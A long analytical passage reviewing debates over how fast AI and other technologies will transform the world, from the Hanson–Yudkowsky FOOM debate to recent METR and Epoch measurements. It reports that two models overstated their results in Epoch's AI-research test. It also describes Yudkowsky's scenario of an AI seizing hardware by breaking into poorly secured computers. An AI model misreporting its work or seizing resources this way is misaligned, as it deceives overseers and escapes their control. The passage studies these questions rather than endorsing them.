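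Skeptics today can name a possible cause of a slowdown, as the chip engineers could. Part of the recent speed-up probably came from companies moving more of their computing power into reinforcement learning. They can raise that share from 1% to 50%, but not much further. After that, growth would have to come from larger budgets or better methods. The trend could then return to a slower exponential without levelling off, so this is mainly a doubt about timing. Meanwhile, horizons have grown from minutes to days in about three years, contrary to what skeptics who predicted an early plateau expected.

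### From capability to social effect

Even a reliable curve of what AI can do does not show how quickly those abilities will have practical effects. Nordmann made a similar point in 2008 about the "lab on a chip", a device that takes many measurements from one drop of blood. He noted that doctors already had more such data than they could use. Without advances in pathology and physiology, faster measurement would not give patients earlier diagnoses.

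Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who are skeptical of rapid transformation, turned this into a general argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that a new ability has to become a product, people have to learn to use the product, and organizations have to rearrange their work around it. In their example, factory owners who merely swapped a steam engine for an electric motor gained little. The large gains came decades later, when owners redesigned the factory floor. On this view, the slowest step limits the pace of change, so a model that becomes ten times more capable in a year does not make a hospital or a court reorganize ten times faster.

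Measurements inside AI research show the same pattern, even though adoption should be easiest there. In METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a training program run faster, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight. This 1.8-fold speed-up is large by the standards of most industries, but much smaller than a tenfold annual rise in task length might suggest. In September, in an earlier report also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI reported that its researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments, but it expected overall progress to speed up less because research has many other bottlenecks.

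Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan restated the case in November 2026 in "The missing quadrant in responses to AI". They now call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, so they accept the direction of METR's curve. They argue that human and organizational change, more than capability, will determine how fast the effects arrive. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They conclude that governments should reform institutions and make society more resilient while there is time. Their position is far from that of Nordmann, who denied that progress was accelerating.

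The argument is strongest for effects that need many people's cooperation, such as changes in medical practice or employment. It is weaker where a few people can use a new ability immediately. A criminal can use AI to break into computers without waiting for institutions to adapt. AI companies can also apply AI to their own research quickly, since they build the models, use them first and can reorganize their laboratories around them. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take automated AI research seriously but do not assume that it will lead to superintelligence.

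## The argument from self-improving machines

In 1965 I. J. Good reasoned that a machine smarter than any person could design a better machine still. He thought this would probably happen before the end of the century. His argument for an intelligence explosion depends on two conditions, not on a growth curve. A machine must be able to improve machines, and those gains must make further gains easier. Transhumanists and their critics mostly argued about the second condition.

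### The Vinge discussion of 1998

Hanson's 1998 discussion on the Extropians list tried to examine Vinge's version of this argument properly. In *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion* (Hanson, 1998), he said he had asked for comments of up to 1,500 words. According to *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, the 34 people he invited included Good, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the physicist Freeman Dyson, the economist Hal Varian and Hanson himself. Vinge answered the 13 comments in writing, and the open debate began on 6 September.

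Some of the written comments were surprisingly skeptical for a group of futurists. More, the founder of the Extropians, had no doubt that human-level AI would come but did not expect it to lead quickly to anything much smarter. He pointed out that people already have human-level intelligence, and that cognitive scientists had not managed to raise it. Even a superintelligence would need money and other people's cooperation to change the world, so he expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". Hanson argued that designers make the easiest improvements first. Computers had made engineers more capable for decades without speeding up Moore's law, because the engineers' tasks had also become harder.

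On the list, Hanson turned to the question of speed in *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims* (1998). Most people would agree, he wrote, that our descendants might build superhuman minds and an unimaginable world if they had a billion years to do it. Vinge expected the minds within decades and the new world a few years later. His reason was an analogy. Natural selection tests a design by letting an animal live or die, a person can test an idea mentally thousands of times faster, and computers would be faster again. Hanson took this to mean that the rate of progress rises with the speed of the processors involved, and he made two objections:

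- Economic growth sped up enormously over the last hundred thousand years, while human brains kept running at the same speed.
- Computers became vastly faster during the twentieth century, while economic growth hardly sped up.

Finney replied to the first objection that many things affect progress, so adding fast computers could still make a difference. He answered the second by suggesting that computers still did too little of the world's thinking to matter. If their total power kept growing, it would overtake that of all human brains within a few decades and might later be millions of times greater. He also doubted that economic growth was the right measure, since laboratories might produce ideas much faster than society could adopt them.

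Hanson was not persuaded. He calculated that even if computing power determined growth and computers came to dominate the economy, output would double about every two years, which was probably too slow for Vinge's scenario. He added that there had always been more ideas than people could put into practice. Narayanan and Kapoor now make much the same point about AI.

Finney showed that the historical record does not rule out Vinge's claim. But he defended the claim by assuming that computers have little effect until they pass some unknown threshold, and nobody could test that assumption until computers passed the threshold.

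On 16 September Vinge reduced his position to two statements: that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued, and that the progress that followed would be harder to understand than past progress. His first-ranked outcome was a very hard takeoff, spread across a network of many small machines. His second was that there would be no singularity, because programmers would never learn to manage complex software.

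Hanson gave up the same day. He complained that Vinge had dramatic opinions about dates and speeds but did not treat them as part of the concept and would not defend them. That left participants with nothing definite to test. Yudkowsky had already offered to supply the missing analysis, since Vinge was busy, but Hanson thought Yudkowsky's assumptions were too unusual to stand in for Vinge's.

### How feedback changes growth

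Two days after giving up on Vinge, Hanson examined a model from one of Yudkowsky's essays, which he called the closest he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive growth. In the model, researchers double the speed of computers every two years. Once computers do the research, the next doubling still takes two years of thinking, but machines that are twice as fast finish it in one calendar year. The one after that takes six months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four years, so the speed becomes infinite after four years.

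Hanson replied that the world's population had tripled since 1930 without a matching fall in the doubling time of computer hardware. He also did not think that doubling the number of chip researchers would halve the doubling time. If more thinking does not shorten the doubling time in proportion, faster thinking may not either. Yudkowsky conceded that the model was an illustration and not a technical argument, but he maintained that progress stops following the human curve once technology raises the intelligence that produces technology.

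The equation dy/dt = m × y^p covers most of the possibilities. Here y is a machine's ability, which starts at 1, m is its initial rate of improvement, and p measures how strongly its present ability affects further improvement. Suppose m is 1 per year.

- If p is ½, each gain helps, but growth is slower than exponential, and y reaches 36 after ten years.
- If p is 1, growth is exponential, and y reaches about 22,000 after ten years.
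- If p is 2, y becomes infinite after one year, or would if no physical limit intervened.

In Yudkowsky's 1998 model, p is 2. Hanson's point that easy improvements run out is a reason to expect a lower value. All three machines start at the same pace, so an observer would have trouble telling them apart early on, as with the exponential and the S-curve.

Yudkowsky returned to the mathematics ten years later in *Hard Takeoff* (2008), using compound interest (a p of 1) as his example. He argued that a self-improving system should either peter out or "go FOOM". A gentle takeoff would need a law of diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which he thought unlikely. One commenter pointed out that his equation doesn't divide growth into these two outcomes, because m can take any value and the doubling time could be an hour or a century. Another commenter, Phil, asked how Yudkowsky could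 disclaim quantitative forecasts yet rule out a takeoff lasting six months.

Yudkowsky answered that you can estimate how small a keyhole is without knowing an object's exact path. He argued that speeds people would find comfortable are a tiny part of all possible speeds, so an AI would probably be much slower or much faster. But nothing picks an AI's speed at random from all possible speeds. As Phil pointed out, people would do all the early work, possibly for many years, and the AI would then depend for a time on a human economy to make its parts. Its progress would therefore start at a human pace, and Yudkowsky needed to explain why that pace would suddenly change.

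### The 2008 debate

*Hard Takeoff* was one post in the long debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky on Overcoming Bias. The main exchange ran through November and December 2008, after a first round in June. Yudkowsky's institute later published the posts as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), a book of more than 700 pages that also includes a transcript of their 2011 live debate. Unlike Vinge, both men defended definite positions.

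Yudkowsky's argument went roughly as follows:

1. Intelligence depends mostly on how a mind is organized. About ten deep insights, or perhaps only one or two, separate existing programs from human ability.
2. A well-designed mind needs little hardware, so a small team could build one.
3. A machine that understands AI research can redesign itself, and each redesign makes it better at producing the next.
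4. AI projects use incompatible designs, so the machine's improvements stay with the machine.
5. Therefore one system could go from unimportant to more capable than everyone else within weeks or hours.

Hanson reached a different conclusion from these premises:

1. Powerful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.
2. A mind's abilities come mainly from the knowledge it has accumulated and the computing power available to it.
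3. As a technology matures, its makers settle on similar designs and copy one another, so improvements spread.
4. Therefore AI would speed up growth across a whole economy, and no single project would take over.

Hanson also expected very fast growth, and thought the economy might come to double every week to every month. By his estimate, Yudkowsky's scenario needed a single AI to grow in capability by more than 20 orders of magnitude in about a week, which is 66 doublings, or one every two and a half hours. At Hanson's own rates, 66 doublings would take between 15 months and five and a half years. Their larger disagreement was about whether one system would get far ahead of all the others.

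Hanson's main historical example was Douglas Engelbart, a computing pioneer who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext to a thousand computer professionals. Hanson argued that if a few key insights and a loop of self-improvement were enough, this team should have pulled far ahead of everyone else. Instead it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about why. Hanson doubted that even seeing modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because he lacked the thousands of minor refinements that make such tools productive.

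Yudkowsky thought the example left out the most important step. Engelbart's tools improved what his team worked with, but not the brains using them. Throughout history, science and technology have changed while the human brain that produced them stayed "untouched in the background". An AI that rewrote itself would change the inventor too. Hanson objected that this theory was new and untested. Economists already studied which innovations raise growth rates, and he wanted to know how Yudkowsky's distinction compared with theirs.

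Yudkowsky used human evolution as evidence that small changes in a mind can have huge effects. People share about 95% of their DNA with chimpanzees, and the brains of human ancestors grew only about fivefold over five million years. He wrote that a successful AI might expand onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes, by renting computers or breaking into poorly secured ones. He compared this with adding uranium to a pile until the chain reaction sustains itself. He called the evolutionary evidence only a light suggestion, because humans and chimpanzees separated long enough ago for many complex adaptations to accumulate. He also accepted that it might not apply to AIs that people program.

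One reader of *Hard Takeoff* questioned whether an AI could rewrite itself so easily. He suspected that its code would be short and already well optimized, and that its mind would consist of a vast number of learned connections that the AI might not understand. That is a good description of the neural networks companies build now. Another commenter answered that an AI able to write a better AI could do that instead of rewriting itself. This would preserve the feedback loop, but the new system may need its own training, which takes time and hardware.

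Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on more than the length of their debate suggests. Hanson listed features that put the winner of a contest far ahead, such as a design that depends on a few crucial choices, or a resource that the first competitor can seize and defend. Leaked information, shared standards and dependence on one another's products keep competitors closer together. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added "recursivity", which is how quickly a competitor can use its output to improve further. They disagreed about which of these features AI would have, a question that later events can partly settle.

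### Outside and inside views

Each man also thought the other was forecasting in the wrong way. In *Outside View of Singularity* (2008), Hanson used a distinction that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo had drawn between forecasting a case from a model of its causes (the inside view) and forecasting it from how similar cases turned out (the outside view). Hanson wrote that people rely too much on inside views because they forget how quickly errors build up in a long chain of reasoning.

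Hanson based his outside view on four occasions when growth sped up: the arrival of animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. The early adopters' advantage seemed to shrink each time. Britain, for example, started the industrial revolution but did not gain much relative to the rest of Western Europe. Hanson thought information now spread more easily and people depended on one another over larger areas. He therefore expected only moderate inequality from the next transition, "nothing like a basement AI taking over the world".

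Hanson forecast a new economic doubling time of a week to a month, based on how much growth had sped up in the past. Animal brains doubled in size about every 34 million years, the number of human hunters every 230,000 years, the number of farmers every 860 years, and the modern economy every 15 years. Growth therefore sped up by factors of about 150, 270 and 57. Dividing 15 years by these factors gives a new doubling time of between three weeks and three months, somewhat longer than Hanson's forecast. The forecast depends on three ratios, the largest nearly five times the smallest, and the quantity measured changes from brain size to population to economic output.

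Yudkowsky objected in June 2008 that Hanson would apply the same doubling time, one month, to any innovation. He thought this would be much too fast if the next big invention were a series of drugs that each added five IQ points, and much too slow if it were a self-improving superintelligence. Hanson answered that his estimate was an average over everything that might come next. That is a fair defence of the average, but such an estimate provides little guidance on what a self-improving AI in particular would do.

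Yudkowsky made his fullest reply in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*. He agreed that outside views work well for homework. In one study, students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it, as they said they had with similar work in the past. A forecaster with many earlier assignments much like the next one can safely ignore a student's reasons why this time will be different. There is no such set of earlier cases for the start of machine self-improvement.

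Without an agreed way to choose comparisons, people can pick the one that supports what they already believe, which Yudkowsky called "reference class tennis". Hanson compared AI with farming and industry. A LessWrong user called taw compared belief in the singularity with beliefs that a new world is coming, which taw said had never come true. Yudkowsky wrote that if he had to choose, he would compare AI with the origin of life and the appearance of human designers, and conclude that anyone who expected business as usual would look foolish. In a comment under *Foom Debate, Again*, a writer chose evolution and expected its violent competition to continue among machines.

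Hanson thought the charge was unfair. He had spent far more time than most people on the details of Yudkowsky's case, so he could hardly be trying to end the conversation, and Yudkowsky conceded that Hanson usually did not do so. Hanson also said that the two views lie on a continuum. He argued that every forecast uses abstractions, and that a forecaster should ask how well others have predicted things with the same ones. He thought economists' ideas about innovation had a better record than "intelligence" and "self-improvement".

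Yudkowsky was right that three or four transitions over 600 million years cannot support as much confidence as 150 homework assignments can. This weakens Hanson's forecast but does not establish Yudkowsky's, because Yudkowsky's own causal argument relied on a single case, human evolution. Hanson's standard is more useful than his list of transitions because people can apply it to both sides by checking which ideas led to correct predictions.

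### What a 2023 review found

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), a review on LessWrong, examined the predictions in the book on which strong evidence had arrived. For each one, the reviewer asked whether the following 15 years would have surprised a reader of Yudkowsky or a reader of Hanson more. Five predictions were fairly easy to judge.

Cyc is a database of facts that its makers have entered by hand since the 1980s in a form a program can reason about. Hanson admired its size and expected serious AI projects to import its knowledge. Yudkowsky thought it understood almost nothing about the real world. He proposed replacing every English word in it with a random string of letters and seeing what the program could still do. The reviewer judged Yudkowsky clearly right, because language models far surpass Cyc without needing its contents. Hanson had partly conceded by 2011.

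Hanson thought machine intelligence was slightly more likely to come first from brain emulation, which means scanning a human brain and running the copy on a computer. Yudkowsky expected programmers to build AI first. The reviewer sided with Yudkowsky but gave him only a little credit, because both men had been very uncertain about dates. Slow progress in emulation has also made Hanson a less obvious spokesman for gradual change. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* says that role passed to Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who restated and extended some of Hanson's arguments in 2018.

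**Sharing knowledge between systems.** Yudkowsky expected sharing knowledge to be hard even for AIs with the same design. If two of them separately formed a concept of an apple, he wrote, their thoughts would be "effectively written in a different language". Hanson expected AI designs to converge, as the designs of early cars had. The reviewer sided with Hanson. Most leading systems use one kind of neural network, the transformer, and developers routinely reuse what one network has learned in another. They can also combine two image generators developed from the same earlier model by averaging the numbers inside them.

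Yudkowsky thought that one project's better methods would seldom help another. Hanson disagreed, and he was right about this too, because a better transformer helps with speech, text and images.

Yudkowsky consistently considered better algorithms more important than more hardware. He guessed that a mind of roughly human intelligence could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996. Hanson credited most advances in AI to cheaper hardware, which let researchers use old methods on a larger scale. The reviewer sided with Hanson on this point and thought it should count for a little more than the prediction about Cyc. Modern AI took off in 2012 with AlexNet, an image-recognition program whose makers used graphics chips to train a much larger network than before. From 2012 to 2020, the computing power that developers used for training doubled about every six months.

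Two other predictions were harder to judge. Hanson thought AI would need the knowledge that human societies have accumulated, while Yudkowsky thought a good enough design could do without much of it. In 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero learned to play the board game Go better than any person, without studying human games. Yudkowsky counted this in his favour, and Hanson answered that he had always expected narrow tools to manage without such knowledge. GPT-4 later learned from a vast amount of human writing, which is better evidence for Hanson's view if language models are the path to general AI. Companies now also train these models by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, so current systems learn from both human writing and their own attempts.

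The other hard case was whether AI would come from a few big insights or many small ones. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had described GPT-4 as better than GPT-3 in a hundred little ways, which fits Hanson's view. But transformers are fairly simple and handle a surprising range of subjects, and Yudkowsky has since said that he predicted something like this. The reviewer searched the book for that prediction and found no clear statement of it.

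The reviewer thought Hanson had done a little better. But the two predictions about sharing rest on nearly the same premise, that AI projects would have incompatible designs. Counting them once leaves two wins each, and the result then depends on how much weight computing power deserves. One reader commented that if people still argue about how a prediction turned out after its time has passed, it might have been as untestable as astrology from the start.

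### Algorithms and hardware since 2023

The verdicts on Cyc and brain emulation have held up since 2023. The leading AI systems are still trained neural networks, and nobody has emulated a human brain. But the verdict on algorithms and computing power now looks too favourable to Hanson.

"A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks" (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so a developer can reach the same level of ability with about a sixth of the computing power needed a year earlier. The 2023 review cited a doubling of computing power every six months, which is fourfold growth a year. If both rates held at once, better algorithms would account for about 56% of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale. This is only a rough comparison because the two figures come from different periods, but it strongly suggests that algorithms play more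 than a minor part.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, went further in "Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier" (December 2026), writing that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in models' capabilities. Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time. Kaplan has access to figures that outside researchers have to guess. The evidence therefore favours Yudkowsky on the relative importance of algorithms in recent years.

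The evidence does not favour Yudkowsky's claim that a small team could manage with little hardware, since every leading system so far has needed hardware on a scale he thought unnecessary. A good desktop computer from 2008 could perform perhaps 10^11 operations per second, so it would need about 30 million years to perform 10^26. Training a model with a hundredth of that total would still take 300,000 years. Yudkowsky's guess was about running a finished mind, which takes far less computing than training one, but a small team would have to produce the mind first.

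Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and experiments need chips. This makes the contributions of algorithms and hardware harder to separate than they seemed in 2008, because each new algorithm depended partly on the hardware used to test it. An AI with excellent ideas would also have to wait for its experiments to finish, unless it could predict their results or get more chips. Better algorithms let some experiments use less computing power, so this limit is not fixed, and nobody knows how far a very capable AI could get around it.

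Neither figure shows whether the improvement came from a few deep insights or from thousands of small ones. A sixfold annual gain could come from one major discovery or from a hundred improvements of less than 2% each, so this part of the debate remains unresolved.

The newer evidence also complicates the conclusion that Hanson was right about sharing. Kaplan reported that public estimates of the computing power behind Anthropic's models had typically been too high. Outsiders evidently did not know how efficient the company's training had become, so at least some of its improvements had not leaked. A reader of Hanson's *Outside View of Singularity* foresaw this in 2008, pointing out that farming and industrial methods are hard to hide, whereas a company can keep an AI's code on its own server.

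If one project pulls ahead, secrecy is a likelier cause than the incompatible designs Yudkowsky emphasized. So far secrecy has not been enough to put one project ahead, since Anthropic and OpenAI were both still releasing leading models in November 2026. This is closer to what Hanson expected, but it doesn't show what would happen if one company's AI could do all of the company's research.

### Can AI do AI research?

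In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky expected the real explosion to come when an AI could do AI theory as human researchers do, well enough to rewrite the standard textbook of the field. He did not think that rewriting its own code would be sufficient. People can now begin to test this part of his forecast.

Epoch AI's "Can AI automate AI R&D yet?" (October 2026) tested whether two models could invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently devised and that the models had not seen. The models spent thousands of dollars on experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the improvement that the human method gives, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their scores are weak evidence that they can invent one.

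These two models fell well short on this task, which fits Hanson's view that useful ideas are hard to find and no single mind supplies many of them. The result doesn't refute Yudkowsky, who expected an intelligence explosion to start only after an AI passes this kind of test. It also comes from only one training method, and the newest models have not had a fair attempt at the task.

AI already speeds up the rest of the work. METR found that capabilities at Anthropic had been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025, which is consistent with a feedback loop, though other causes may have contributed. A gradual speed-up like this fits Hanson's forecast better than Yudkowsky's, which was that self-improvement would either peter out or explode. But Yudkowsky was describing a system that improves itself without help, and people still choose the problems, judge the results and invent many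 of the methods.

Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, shows how much the remaining human share of the work limits the overall speedup. If AI makes a fraction f of research s times faster and the rest continues at the old speed, research as a whole becomes 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s) times faster. If AI does its share 1,000 times faster than people, research as a whole goes about five times faster when that share is 80%, about 91 times faster when it is 99%, and 1,000 times faster when it is 100%.

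Most of the gain therefore comes at the end, which gives Yudkowsky a better argument for a sudden jump than his analogy with chimpanzees. An observer could see years of moderate acceleration, then much faster progress as the last human steps disappeared. The argument fails if some slow step cannot be eliminated. Waiting for experiments to run on a limited number of chips may be such a step, and it would slow an AI researcher as much as a human one.

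## The objection that minds and molecules are too complicated

Most transhumanist forecasters were inventors, programmers or philosophers, yet many of their forecasts depended on biology or chemistry. Specialists in those fields often replied that a brain or a molecular machine looks easy to build only to people who have never worked on one. Specialists know more about the obstacles, but someone may find a different approach that avoids them.

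### The August 2010 exchange

Kurzweil spoke in August 2010 at the Singularity Summit, the Singularity Institute's annual conference. Ganapati's *Reverse-Engineering of Human Brain Likely by 2020*, written for *Wired*, reported that Kurzweil thought a simulated brain might be only a decade away. Another version of the report, HITB's *Reverse-Engineering of Human Brain Likely by 2030* (2010), gave two decades. The earlier date caused most of the outrage.

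The *Wired* report also set out Kurzweil's calculation of how complicated the brain's design is:

1. The human genome has 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities and so carries 2 bits, which makes 6 billion bits, or about 800 million bytes.
2. Much of the genome is repetition, so a computer could compress it to about 50 million bytes without losing anything.
3. About half of that describes the brain, which leaves 25 million bytes.
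4. At 25 bytes per line, this equals a million lines of computer code.

Terry Sejnowski, who ran a computational neurobiology laboratory at the Salk Institute, agreed with Kurzweil that a million lines of code might be enough to simulate the brain. Kurzweil added that even a perfect simulation would do nothing until someone trained it.

Myers, in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, called the first premise "utterly false". He wrote that the genome contains molecular tools and rules for when cells use them, not the brain's design, and that the brain takes shape as billions of cells respond to one another and to their surroundings. His example was RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids that helps control cell growth. By his estimate, Kurzweil's method would reduce RHEB to 12 bytes, but biologists learned what it does only by experiment, because its effects depend on several other proteins.

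The figure of 12 bytes is unfair to Kurzweil because most of the compression comes from sequences that recur many thousands of times, and the code for a single protein shrinks very little. The code for RHEB takes three base pairs per amino acid, or about 138 bytes in all. Myers's point still holds, since a biologist can't learn what the protein does from those 138 bytes either.

Kurzweil replied on his blog, in passages that Futurismic's *Singularity slapfight* and others reprinted. He wrote that his estimate had been two decades and that he had never proposed to work out the brain from the genome. He expected researchers to study neurons, scan their connections and model groups of them. He said he had mentioned the genome only to answer people who thought a comparable system would need trillions of lines of code. He still maintained that the genome limits how much information a brain can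 hold before it interacts with its environment. He also argued that the brain's structure is repetitive, citing the cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement and has a module of four types of neuron that recurs about ten billion times.

Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain*, said that he did not care about the date. He objected that Kurzweil had never measured what scientists already knew about the brain or what they still needed to learn, so "exponential growth" had no baseline. He also compared the genome to an Intel processor, arguing that counting the chip's transistors would not show that Microsoft Word is simple. On the repeated modules, he wrote that neurons of the same type differ like snowflakes, and that the differences matter.

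Steven Novella, a neurologist and scientific skeptic, assessed the quarrel in *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010). He thought Myers was too harsh and agreed with Kurzweil that researchers would eventually build an artificial brain, but he agreed more with Myers overall. A brain's design is incomplete without experience, because the visual cortex needs sight to organize itself and the language areas need speech.

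Novella also explained why exponentially improving tools may not produce exponential progress. The last tenth of the genome was about as hard to read as the first, so faster machines finished the job ahead of schedule. But in speech recognition, Kurzweil's specialty, each small gain in accuracy seemed much harder than the one before. Novella expected brain research to resemble speech recognition. Within a few years, however, neural networks trained on large collections of recordings had made speech recognition far more accurate.

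### What the genome calculation supports

One measure of an object's complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, which mathematicians call its Kolmogorov complexity. For a brain, the calculation should read:

description of the brain ≤ G + D + E

G is the compressed genome. D describes whatever reads the genome, including the egg cell and the chemistry inside it. E is the information from the rest of the body and the outside world.

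Kurzweil counted only the information in the genome. A reader of Slashdot's *Ray Kurzweil Responds To PZ Myers* noticed the omission and compared the genome to a program that prints "Hello World", which can be tiny because it has a whole computer to run it. The information needed to describe the chemistry that acts on the genome may still be modest, since the laws of chemistry take little space to write down, but Kurzweil did not estimate it. The amount of information that comes from the environment is small for an embryo and enormous for an adult.

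Myers also made a mistake when he wrote that the size of the seed sets no limit because development adds information to it. A fixed process can add information only if it comes from outside or from chance. Chance does make every brain's wiring different, but an engineer who wants a working brain, rather than a copy of a particular one, can use any random numbers. The processor in Myers's example runs Word only because programmers elsewhere wrote Word, and their work belongs under E in the formula.

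Kurzweil had addressed part of this objection years earlier in *One Half an Argument*, a reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier that the website Edge published. He put the useful genome at 23 million bytes and estimated that describing the brain's connections would take a million times more information than the genome holds. He explained the gap by saying that the genome specifies processes that begin partly at random and then organize themselves as a person encounters the world.

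So the calculation is a reasonable answer to the claim that engineers must write trillions of lines of code by hand. It doesn't support 2030 or any other date, because a short program can be very hard to find. A 128-bit encryption key is only 16 bytes long, yet a computer testing a billion billion keys per second would need about ten trillion years to try them all. A short program can also be slow to run. Growing a brain from simulated DNA would mean computing the chemistry of billions of cells over months or years.

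### Drexler, Smalley and the assembler

Chemists had raised the same kind of objection to molecular nanotechnology, the proposal to build objects by placing individual atoms or molecules. The engineer Eric Drexler popularized the idea in *Engines of Creation* (1986), where he called the machines that would do this "assemblers". According to *Rupturing The Nanotech Rapture* (Jones, 2008), transhumanists expected assemblers to end scarcity, abolish death and repair the body's defects.

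Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a form of carbon, dismissed the idea of robots that place individual atoms in *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, an article in the September 2001 *Scientific American*. He asked how soon such robots would appear and answered "never". He argued that a robot placing an atom would also have to control all the atoms around it, and that the fingers needed to do this, themselves made of atoms, would not fit into a space a billionth of a metre across. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. He also described a "sticky fingers" problem, in which an atom would cling to the finger holding it. Finney posted long extracts to the Extropians list that August and said they contained little new for people who knew Smalley's criticisms.

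Drexler answered with an open letter. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced the full exchange for the magazine *Chemical & Engineering News*. Drexler wrote that he had never proposed such fingers, and that his machines would bring reactive molecules together in the right position and let them bond, as enzymes do. Smalley focused on the comparison to enzymes, replying that they work in water and that nothing that works in water can make steel or a crystal of silicon.

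Drexler then said that his factories would contain no enzymes. They would use conveyors and positioning arms in a dry, sealed space, and careful positioning would prevent most unwanted reactions. Smalley thought that pushing two molecules together would usually produce the wrong reaction, and that very few reactions would work this way. He accused Drexler of living in "a pretend world where atoms go where you want".

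Smalley had read essays by Houston schoolchildren, nearly half of whom assumed that self-replicating robots were possible, and he told Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children." Drexler thought false reassurance would leave the United States unprepared for a dangerous technology, and he asked for an independent scientific review.

Richard Jones, a physicist who doubted Drexler's plans, did not think Smalley had won. In *Did Smalley deliver a killer blow to Drexlerian MNT?*, a post on his blog *Soft Machines*, he pointed out that Smalley's reasoning would rule out ordinary chemistry. Molecules in a flask can rearrange themselves in countless ways, but most take the path that needs the least energy, without any fingers to guide them. Jones cited an experiment in which researchers used a microscope tip to bring two molecules together and bond them, though it was done at 20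 degrees above absolute zero and needed an electric current. A commenter added that some enzymes work without water, contrary to one of Smalley's main claims. Philip Moriarty, a physicist who moves atoms with such microscopes, also thought that Smalley had misunderstood the proposal, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly*. However, Moriarty doubted that the method would extend to most materials.

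Jones's own objections were more specific. In *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*, he noted that the surfaces of small diamond clusters can rearrange themselves into something like graphite, so a tiny diamond gear might not keep its shape. Heat makes every part wobble, and simulations had found more friction than Drexler estimated. The machinery would need a near-perfect vacuum inside while taking in raw materials from a world full of water and oxygen. Living cells take in molecules with soft pumps that sometimes let in the wrong ones. Finally, nobody had explained how to get from wet, flexible machines to dry, rigid ones.

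For each problem, Jones named a calculation or experiment that would help settle it. He said he would reject a $50 million development programme but would give $2 million to these preliminary studies. One supporter said enthusiasts should welcome exactly this kind of criticism. Another saw no point in debating Jones until someone had won a prize for building a working device. Jones answered that people deserve a serious hearing only if they can say what would change their minds.

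Few researchers took up his questions. Foresight Institute's *What kind of nanomachines will advanced nanotechnology use* concedes that nobody had made a substantial effort to resolve them since 2008. Drexler co-founded the institute, so it had no reason to exaggerate the neglect. The absence of assemblers is therefore fairly good evidence against the optimists' dates, but weak evidence for Smalley's claim that assemblers can never be built.

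### Aaronson and the complexity brake

In his 2008 essay *The Singularity Is Far*, Aaronson shared Kurzweil's wish to end disease and death and accepted that known physics allowed it. But his work on unsolved mathematical problems had taught him to ask which easier question someone would have to answer first. For human-level AI, there were many such questions that nobody could answer. If forced to guess, he expected "a slog of many more centuries or millennia", though he allowed for surprises.

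He also questioned whether future minds would be incomprehensible. Beyond a fairly low threshold, any computer can simulate any other, given enough time and memory. A superhuman mind might therefore be like a very fast person, whose history humans could follow in slow motion. This offers limited reassurance, because a mind running 10,000 times faster than ours would do a year's thinking in 53 minutes.

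Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Aaronson was mistaking his ignorance of how to build AI for knowledge that it was far away. He wrote that powered flight still looked fifty years off or impossible when it was five years off. Another commenter, Michael Vassar, could think of hardly any goal that people had reached through millennia of steady progress. Yudkowsky acknowledged that his reply did not show AI was near, but it does show that Aaronson's list of unanswered questions could not support an estimate in centuries.

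The best-known name for this objection is the "complexity brake", from *The Singularity Isn't Near* by Allen and Greaves (2011). Paul Allen was a co-founder of Microsoft who had also funded a brain-research institute. The paper argued that as scientists study a natural system more deeply, they need more specialized knowledge and more elaborate theories, so each further step takes longer. Allen and Greaves therefore expected neuroscience to slow down, whereas Kurzweil's timetable required it to speed up massively. They added that a wiring diagram of the brain would not be enough to explain how it works, just as a complete drawing of a bird's anatomy does not explain how the bird flies.

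In *Kurzweil Responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen had apparently not read the book whose title he was mocking. He argued that an engineer who wants to replace a pancreas works out what one kind of cell does and reproduces that, without copying every part of every cell. He also repeated the genome calculation to show that the brain's circuits cannot all have separate designs. This is a fair answer to the claim that researchers must understand every detail, but it doesn't explain how they would find out which details they can ignore.

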